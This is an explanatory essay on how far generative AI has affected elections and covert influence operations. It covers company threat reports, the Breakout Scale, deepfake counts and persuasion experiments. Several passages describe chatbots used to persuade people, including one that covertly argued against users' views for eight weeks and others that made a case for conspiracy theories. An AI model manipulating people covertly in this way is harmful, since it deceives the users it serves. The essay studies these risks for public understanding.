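# Independent Research on AI's Effect on Elections and Influence Operations

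## What AI companies report, and what outsiders can see

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. Governments and hired firms ran such operations long before generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Almost anyone has been able to use these systems since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people who study elections have worried about what propagandists would do with them. Much of the public evidence comes from company threat reports, in which AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and social media platforms such as Meta, describe misuse they found and stopped.

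OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that the company had banned. The operators were using them to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and carried a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. An article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. None of the articles came from OpenAI's models.

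A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In January 2024, according to Business Insider, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary. A cheap fake misleads without AI, by cropping, slowing, cutting or mislabelling real footage. In May 2019, for example, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made. "AI slop" is low-quality AI content produced in bulk.

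### Four meanings of "impact"

People who argue about whether AI affected an election are often talking about different things. They may mean how many posts, articles or fake recordings an operation made, and how much faster AI let it work. They may mean how many people it reached, for which the usual evidence is organic engagement (views, likes, comments and shares from real people outside the operation's own accounts). Or they may mean whether it changed people's beliefs, or their votes. A large result on one of these is weak evidence about the next. For example, the Burke Institute's operators built a sham think tank, but their typical social media post got few views.

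No single observer can measure all four.

| Observer | Sees directly | Can measure | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and answers on its own service | Material produced with its models | Work done with other models; often, where the material went |
| Social media platform | Accounts and their behaviour on its own apps | People reached there | Other apps; what readers came to believe |
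| Outside investigator | Public posts, websites, press coverage | People reached, as far as public counts show it | Private messages, prompts, account records |
| Experimenter | Volunteers' answers before and after they read or hear something | Beliefs changed, among those volunteers | Whether a real operation would ever have reached them |

Votes changed appears nowhere in the "can measure" column. Ballots are secret, and nobody can rerun an election without the deepfakes to compare results.

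Developers sometimes see more than the table suggests, because operators use chatbots for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins, tidy lists of usernames, and edit internal work reports that revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT declined, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, so OpenAI learned about operations whose propaganda it had not supplied.

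A developer can still see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. Anthropic has seen people it blocked move to open-source models, which anyone can download and run privately, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Those cases involved surveillance, but propagandists could do the same, and the developer would then receive none of their prompts.

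Outside investigators, such as the firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), start with what anyone can find online, but they also depend on the companies. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, observed that what was known about influence operations came largely from social media companies' data, and that a campaign's effects were hard to measure even after it had been exposed.

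### The forecast of January 2023

Researchers set out what they expected from AI propaganda before there was much of it to study. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts and a yearlong collaboration between Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI. OpenAI, where Girish Sastry worked and another co-author was a contractor, thus helped write a forecast about its own kind of product. The report covers text and leaves out deepfake video.

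They sorted their predictions under three headings borrowed from the disinformation researcher Camille François.

- **Actors.** Cheaper propaganda would attract more groups, and more varied ones. Propagandists for hire would gain an edge by automating their writing.
- **Behaviour.** Campaigns would grow in scale. Expensive tactics, such as testing messages across several platforms, would become cheap, and new ones would appear, such as chatbots that work on one person at a time.
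- **Content.** Messages would become more credible, especially from writers who lacked the language or culture of their targets. They would also be harder to discover, since investigators often caught campaigns by their copied-and-pasted text and a language model can word every post differently.

Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less sure how. One of the unknowns they listed was when easy-to-use text generators would become publicly available, although ChatGPT had been released some weeks before they published.

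Most of these predictions are about the material that operations produce. The same paper divided an operation into stages: someone builds a model, the propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist distributes the text, and the audience comes to believe it. Language models make the writing cheaper but do much less to get a post in front of strangers, so a forecast about production could be accurate even if reach barely changed. The prediction about discovery needs a qualification, because using a commercial chatbot exposed one operation. OpenAI's inquiry into the Burke Institute began with AI-written posts and led to the wider operation. Operators running a private model would not have left that trail.

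Goldstein and colleagues also pointed out that a platform would struggle to know whether a campaign used a language model unless the developer helped trace the text. This matters for the companies' later statements about 2024, because each company judged the year from its own part of the evidence.

### What the companies concluded about 2024

As many as two billion people were due to vote in 2024. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that the feared risks of AI had not materialised in a significant way and that any impact was "modest and limited in scope". He reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the major election periods, and that covert networks had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation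 gains" from generative AI. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden.

Three days after the US election, OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five politicians in the month before the vote. The company also reported seeing no evidence that influence operations aimed at the election had gone viral or built lasting audiences by using its models.

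The refusal counts are probably the least informative of these numbers, because they measure demand for pictures of politicians on one service. A request for a birthday card with Trump on it counts the same as a request from a propagandist, someone who tried twenty wordings counts twenty times, and nobody knows how many people turned to another image generator. Meta's 1% is closer to a measure of harm, but it depends on which posts fact-checkers chose to rate and whether they recognised the AI ones. Clegg himself noted that influence operations had shifted activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. Fake videos about the US election, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps, so a conclusion based on Meta's apps could miss most of their audience.

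Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use of its chatbot Claude, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Most of this was not misuse. In about two-thirds of the election conversations, people asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, and the company took roughly 100 enforcement actions worldwide over the year, some of them only warnings. Claude also produced only text, so it could not make deepfakes. Even so, small percentages can mislead. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an essay by a former adviser to Facebook, recalls that executives there used to point out that politics was only about 6% of what users saw, which did little to reassure people who thought that a small share of something so large could still shape an election.

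### The Breakout Scale

Percentages of use cannot separate a failed operation from a successful one. For that, OpenAI relies on a yardstick that Ben Nimmo, a co-founder of DFRLab, devised while he was director of investigations at Graphika. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020, wanted a way for investigators to compare operations while they were still uncovering them. He revised it in a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). An investigator asks how many platforms the material is on and how many communities it has reached, a community being a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source. "Platforms" include newspapers and celebrities as well as social media. The answers place the operation in one of six categories:

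1. It stays on one platform and in one community. Nimmo's example is a ring of Twitter bots that retweet one another and that nobody else retweets.
2. It appears on several platforms without escaping the community where the operators posted, or it reaches several communities on a single platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, and real users typically ignored them.
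3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage managed this in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to pick up its material.
4. Mainstream media report it uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks.
5. A celebrity amplifies it, and politicians count. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiled trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
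6. It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect in the real world, in policy or in diplomacy. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that a long-running operation, Indian Chronicles, had staged.

Nimmo explicitly said that the scale measures potential impact. Material fails if nobody sees it, but it can also reach many people without persuading any of them. Categories One to Five track people reached, and only Category Six concerns consequences. A category also describes a moment in a campaign better than the whole campaign. Spamouflage was usually in Category Two, but it rose to Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

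The scale also has ties to technology companies. Nimmo, who designed it, disclosed that he had received access to Facebook data for his broader research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave Brookings general funding. He later worked as an investigator at Meta and then at OpenAI, so developers rate their findings on a scale designed by someone who went on to work in the industry. These ties do not make the categories wrong, since anyone can check a rating against public posts and press coverage.

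OpenAI's grades were mostly low for more than two years. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three, partly because the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It rated the public activity of the operation behind the X account Focus Lens News at the low end of Category Two, but conceded that it had too little evidence to assess the covert part.

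OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported that the campaigns it described were the first OpenAI had considered high-impact. Iranian operators had invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the US-Iran conflict to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the same operators' social media comments, which drew little response, Category Two.

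The Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", reached Category Five. Its operators appear to have run a research centre in Latin America whose local staff did not know whom they were working for. They also spread fake audio, including a clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Stories matching this claim ran in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

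An operation can reach Category Five mainly for reasons other than AI. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. In most cases, it did not see the Russian operators use its models to write campaign material. The Iranian case better supports the 2023 prediction about credible content. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR, in remarks that Bot Mutiny quoted, that AI helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

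The scale can also underrate an operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it fits only operations that seek a mass audience. The paper's main example is a service Anthropic exposed in 2025 that ran fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic thought such work needed measures of "relationship building and community integration". A persona that spends months winning the trust of forty people in a local group might never be rated above Category One.

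### Which cases reach the public

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company had identified, so readers who treat them as a representative sample will think ordinary misuse is more inventive than it is. Self-interest may also play a part. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerned Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, a complaint that many Americans make sincerely and that is awkward for OpenAI's business. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout and rated a companion cluster Category One, yet it presented the activity as a test of narratives against "a foundation of US technological leadership". Small cases can still be worth publishing. Investigators could tie the Corbyn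 leak to Secondary Infektion because others had documented the operation's habits while it was still failing. But a steady run of such reports can make foreign propaganda seem more powerful than its audiences would justify.

A company can report only the operations it catches. Its reports leave out operators who run private models and those who build trust too quietly to be noticed. Outside researchers have tried to get around this by collecting cases themselves, and they have come to different conclusions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election uses of AI, and CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for emerging technology and security, has studied incidents. It is unclear whether company threat reports make the threat look larger or smaller than it is.

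## The case that AI's effect on elections is overstated

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues forecast that AI would make propaganda cheaper, more plentiful and more convincing. Later that year, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) accepted in *Misinformation reloaded?* that some of this could happen but argued that it would matter little. Their argument covers misinformation from any source, not only covert influence operations. If they are right, company threat reports tend to make the danger look larger than it is, because most of what a developer can document is the production of propaganda, which was never what limited propagandists.

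### Demand, attention and the price of an audience

Extra misinformation changes what people consume only if they want more of it than they can already find. Simon, Altay and Mercier found no sign of such unmet demand. False stories are abundant and rarely paywalled, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. Most of the consumption is by a small group of very active users, who differ from others in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in having better access. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. A new false post also has to compete with everything else on the screen for people's limited attention.

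Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the argument after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They allowed an exception for places and moments where little other information circulates, since AI content could have a stronger effect there. Breaking news creates such a gap, as does a local race that no newspaper covers.

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier were no more worried about better-made fakes than about more numerous ones. Photoshop had long let people make convincing fake images, yet many propagandists did not bother. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI could also help journalists make reliable news more appealing. Because reliable content is so much more common, they estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance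 toward misinformation.

A made-up example shows why the number is so large. Suppose 5 of every 100 items a person sees are misleading. If AI doubles the appeal of those items and leaves the rest unchanged, the person sees 10 misleading items for every 95 reliable ones, and the misleading share rises from 5% to about 9.5%. For the person to see equal numbers of both, the misleading items would need 19 times their original appeal, or 99 times if only 1 item in 100 were misleading to begin with.

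But half of a person's news is a strange threshold for harm, since nobody has shown that misinformation matters only once it reaches that share. In the same example, doubling its appeal nearly doubles the amount the person sees. The average also obscures the small group who see a great deal of it.

By 2025, Simon and Altay assumed that cheap, polished content would help producers of misinformation more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect, and they now based their case on trust rather than quality. They argued that people trust a poor phone video shared by the BBC more than a polished one from a stranger, and that AI can do little to make the stranger more trustworthy. This argument holds for anonymous accounts but is weaker for the Iranian operators who invented journalists, because they gained credibility from the real outlets that ran their articles.

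The 2023 paper distinguished writing a personalised message from delivering it. A chatbot can tailor a message to a young mother in Ohio, but the propagandist still has to find her and pay to reach her, and generative AI does not make that cheaper. Political advertising also has small effects, whether or not campaigns target it. Later research has mostly supported the doubts about tailoring. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a UK experiment with more than 42,000 participants in which chatbots that included many facts were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did little.

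Chatbots might pose as real people, form relationships with many individuals and then feed them misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention this possibility only in a footnote, where they set it aside as "entirely speculative". It has become less speculative since Anthropic exposed a fake-persona service, although nobody has shown that the personas changed anyone's mind.

The authors also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out a larger harmful effect elsewhere. The 2025 paper covers only broadly democratic systems. Much of the argument depends on most people using trusted news outlets, so it should weaken where such outlets are missing.

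### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

*Misinformation reloaded?* was largely a prediction. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked a similar prediction of their own against a year of elections. They took every case in the AI Elections Project, WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in political content worldwide, and sorted the cases by intent. They counted a fake recording of a candidate saying something they never said as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's unintentional error about an election, or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech.

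They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and without those the count is 39 of 74. (They corrected an earlier version of the essay, which said most uses were not deceptive.) Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use. In 19 of 22 campaign cases, the apparent aim was to improve the materials, not to mislead anyone. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to read his typed messages aloud at meet-and-greets. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

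Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make each of the 39 deceptive items without AI, by hiring Photoshop experts, video editors or voice actors. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

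The fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters illustrates the argument that AI's effect is overstated. Every voter heard the same recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily. Placing the calls cost the same either way, so AI saved the caller roughly one actor's fee. Rules against such robocalls already existed, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. The trick also required voters to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote, and it is unclear how many did. The argument would fail for a system that held a different conversation with each voter, because it would replace many paid callers. None of the cost estimates cover such a system.

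This is good evidence that people can deceive voters without AI, but weaker evidence about how much AI deception took place, because a database of known cases contains only what somebody noticed. It would not include a fake that everyone believed, and it would probably miss thousands of AI-written comments from sham accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many entries might be missing, though they noted that a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133. The seven-to-one ratio of documented fakes also does not measure how many people saw each kind.

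A different weakness of the cost estimates is that they cover only one item at a time. If a human-made fake costs $200, any campaign can afford one, but 5,000 different fakes would cost $1 million, and a model could produce them for a small fraction of that. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI cuts the cost of making misinformation but not the cost of distributing it, so most of the 5,000 would go unseen. Their argument therefore depends on whether cheaper production also makes distribution cheaper.

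### Fear of the law, and a market for reach

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The team was led from Microsoft Research, so it was not wholly independent of the industry. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India also to influencers, consultants and others who make political content. They too found few deceptive deepfakes, but they explicitly disagreed with *Misinformation reloaded?* and the 78-case analysis about the reason. In their account, people held back because they feared being prosecuted or losing their reputation.

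The Indian creators were open about this. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media company, began adding a visible watermark to his work after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal. The owner of a large Instagram page said he would get no more work if people caught him doing something shady. Indian fact-checkers noticed that voice clones made with ElevenLabs dropped off when the company began charging for them. The fee, about a dollar a month, was too small to deter anyone, but paying it linked users to an identifiable account.

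If deepfakes are scarce because they offer little advantage over cheap fakes, they should stay scarce everywhere. But if fear deters creators, it deters only those whom a court or an employer can find. Daepp and colleagues thought that legal and reputational risk would therefore do little to stop foreign operators and troll groups with disposable accounts. Both explanations may be partly true, and interviews cannot show how much each contributes, particularly because the team did not interview creators in Taiwan.

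Their evidence on distribution fits the sceptics' case less well. Campaigns in India bought reach by hiring influencers and paying content farms, which build up audiences in order to sell access to them. This partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since reach still cost money. But AI was also making reach easier to get. An influencer explained that fact-checkers spot a campaign when many accounts push a hashtag with the same caption, and that ChatGPT supplied more varied captions than a hired writer would. The researchers call this technique "AIPasta", after the older practice of copying and pasting. The AI-written captions helped posts stay up long enough for people to see them, so production and distribution were not separate in this case. The interviews do not show how many people such posts reached or persuaded.

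Sorting cases by deceptive intent is also a poor way to judge whether they influenced voters. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team deliberately made an image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI, because the intended audience did not care whether it was real. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the avatars as ordinary propaganda that would have cost very little without AI. Their point about cost is fair, but the avatars could still have influenced voters without deceiving them.

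### How persuasive is a chatbot?

All these arguments assume that voters are hard to persuade. Simon and Altay assembled strong evidence for this. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they detected no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found minimal effects. However, these experiments tested ads, which cannot answer questions as a chatbot can.

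According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, researchers recruited more than 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024 to talk to a chatbot for about six minutes. Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional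 canvassers did.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Nearly half of the participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Kapoor and Narayanan had written that false claims would rarely persuade people on the other side, with or without AI. The experiment tested policy arguments, not fabricated news, but it makes their claim less convincing.

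Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This undermines a reassurance in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which suggested that chatbots might persuade better when the evidence is on their side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and the one arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make one. Those protections depend on the developer, and an operator running a private model could leave them out.

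Simon and Altay also wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. That is now out of date, at least for ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

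The effects fade, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. To get the full benefit, a campaign would have to reach people shortly before they voted or talk to them repeatedly.

### Why an experiment is not a campaign

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, an advantage no campaign has. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. A typical experiment guarantees that people receive the message and measures whether they accept it. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points when they talk to it, but only 1 in 100 of the voters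 a campaign approaches agrees to talk. The average shift among everyone approached is then a tenth of a point. The few who agree may also be unusually curious or undecided, in which case the 10 points would not apply to the other 99 even if they talked to it.

According to Simon, the same researchers estimated that chatbots still cost less per persuaded voter than conventional methods, at $48 to $75 compared with $100, after counting the cost of reaching people. They doubted that chatbots would work at scale, because a campaign can always buy more advertising but may soon run out of people willing to argue with a chatbot.

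Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so whoever controls a popular one could try to persuade them without first having to attract their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this possibility on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation.

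Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Their result supports the sceptics more directly than anything from 2023, since the covert chatbot already had its audience and still had little effect. However, the covert and open versions also differed in how much they talked about the policy, so the gap between them does not show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. The experiment is also a limited guide to elections because it covered one economic policy, not a choice of candidate. A single point could still matter in a very close race if the company behind a popular chatbot chose to push one side, although a foreign propagandist would not normally have that kind of control.

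Simon's position has changed with the evidence. In 2023 he and his co-authors doubted both that AI would persuade people and that it would reach them. By September 2026 he was calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and basing most of his argument on the difficulty of getting people's attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no evidence of them persuading people outside experiments. This is some evidence that AI has had little effect, but it is weaker than it would be for deepfakes or viral posts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and private conversations leave no public record for outside researchers to count.

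## The case that incident counts miss real harm

In 2024, CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute published three studies of AI interference in elections. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, CETaS found no good evidence that AI had changed a result. But its researchers argued that AI fakes were hurting candidates and confusing voters in ways that a count of incidents would not show. If they are right, company threat reports may understate the harm, because these reports focus on covert operations and how far those operations spread.

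### How CETaS counted

In the first study, from May 2024, CETaS looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due later in 2024 and found AI-enabled interference in 19 (Horton, 2024, *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*). That is 17%, but the share among elections already held must have been higher, because the 112 included votes still to come. The study also counted each election only once, however many fakes appeared in it.

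In September 2024, CETaS counted individual fakes from the UK, French and European Parliament elections, which it had followed through June and July. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that CETaS identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK and 11 in the other two elections combined. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, lead author Sam Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that CETaS had monitored "open-source literature" about the UK campaign. Most of the misuse he described came from news reports by outlets such as the BBC and Channel 4. He did not say how many views made a fake "viral".

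A fake entered the count only if it spread widely, somebody wrote about it, and somebody established that AI had made it. The last step is hard even for governments. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that UK ministers refused the ban on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell what is real.

The low count is still reassuring about the outcome people feared most, because a fake that fooled millions of British voters would probably have made the news. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, describes another study, which found that only one in 20 Britons recognised any of the most widely shared political deepfakes. Stockwell's explanation for the lack of effect was that there was little AI content compared with false statements by influencers and politicians, and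 that the people who saw it often agreed with it already.

In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), CETaS added that most of the viral AI content in the UK campaign came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. Foreign operators were less successful. A Russian-linked network called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims, but it left the prompts in many of the articles. The articles drew little engagement until Russian influencers shared some of them with tens of thousands of followers. Company threat reports are designed to catch operations like CopyCop. They would not normally include a member of the public who fakes a candidate's voice as a joke, although the public made most of the fakes that spread in this election.

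### Three American deepfakes

The November study covered the US presidential campaign. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's digest of the study, quotes CETaS as finding "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation than in elections earlier that year, though the volumes were "still relatively moderate". The most common kind was a smear that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something disreputable. CETaS also found fake celebrity endorsements and bots linked to Russia and China. Some of the Chinese-linked accounts ran polls on campaign issues, which let them collect demographic details about American voters.

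A survey from the time found that 48% of US respondents felt political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. CETaS commissioned a more useful analysis of how three of the best-known deepfakes spread. A parody video of Kamala Harris peaked after Elon Musk reshared it, and the ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans and showed no signs of being bots. Another video appeared to show a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its ten most influential sharers included three news organisations and a fact-checker, which correctly reported that it was fake and, in doing so, showed it to more people.

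This fits the sceptics' argument that distribution matters more than production, since famous people and newsrooms supplied the audience. But an amateur's fake can also reach a huge audience for free if the right person likes it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2025) judged it difficult to predict which piece of disinformation will gain exposure, so a year in which most fakes were ignored is only a rough guide to the next year.

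Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, wrote that researchers had found a lack of evidence of "any measurable impact" on the US result. The word "measurable" matters because CETaS could see who shared a video, but not which undecided voters in Pennsylvania watched it or what they did afterwards. The finding therefore rules out a large and obvious effect, but not a small one. CETaS asked for laws to give researchers access to the platforms' data on harmful campaigns, which would at least show who had been exposed.

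### Harm short of a changed result

CETaS's evidence is strongest on the harassment of candidates. It recorded spikes in online abuse against people targeted by the UK fakes. People also made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it distressed them. This harm can occur even if nobody believes the fake and few people see it. A pornographic clip that circulates among a few hundred people would rate very low on the Breakout Scale but might still lead its target to leave politics. CETaS feared a "chilling effect" on future candidates, especially women. That is plausible, but CETaS gave no figures on how many people had declined to stand.

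There is less evidence of confusion. CETaS observed users who could not tell whether election material was authentic, but this does not show how many people were confused. The research that PetaPixel summarised also found that social media users mistook real photos for AI more often than the reverse. Voters who make that error are rejecting true information, and no database of fakes will record it.

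CETaS documented two cases of this. Some Americans claimed that Joe Biden's televised address about withdrawing from the race was a deepfake, citing the colour of his skin. In Britain, a Reform party candidate had a profile picture that looked as if AI had edited it. Conspiracy theorists wrongly decided that he did not exist, and he received abuse. CETaS blamed exaggerated warnings about AI for creating the conditions in which such theories thrive, so researchers and companies who overstate the threat may cause some of this harm.

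Neither case is a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because neither man escaped blame for something he had really done. To demonstrate one, researchers would need to find a politician who dismissed a genuine recording as AI-made and kept support they would otherwise have lost. The CETaS cases show that the public is ready to believe such a denial, which the liar's dividend requires, but they don't show that anyone has benefited from one.

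The claim about partisanship is the weakest of the four. CETaS thought that the American deepfakes "more likely consolidated pre-existing beliefs" than swayed undecided voters. Its tracking shows that committed partisans shared the Harris parody, but not that watching it made them more committed, which would have required measuring their views before and after.

Declining trust in democracy is also hard to link to AI. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* concluded that Canada's information environment had not altered the outcome but was "steadily eroding" democratic trust. It also found that public trust in the electoral process stayed relatively strong during the campaign, even as allegations of fraud gained ground on X and YouTube. The erosion may be real and slow, but the Observatory attributed it to influencers, polarisation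 and weak platform governance as well as digital manipulation, so AI's share is unknown.

### Why the totals for 2024 disagree

Other researchers counted AI incidents in the same year and reached very different totals. Kapoor and Narayanan used WIRED's list of 78. The German Marshall Fund counted 133 from September 2023 onward. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a global body of researchers, found 215 across 50 countries. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) found 231 in the United States alone.

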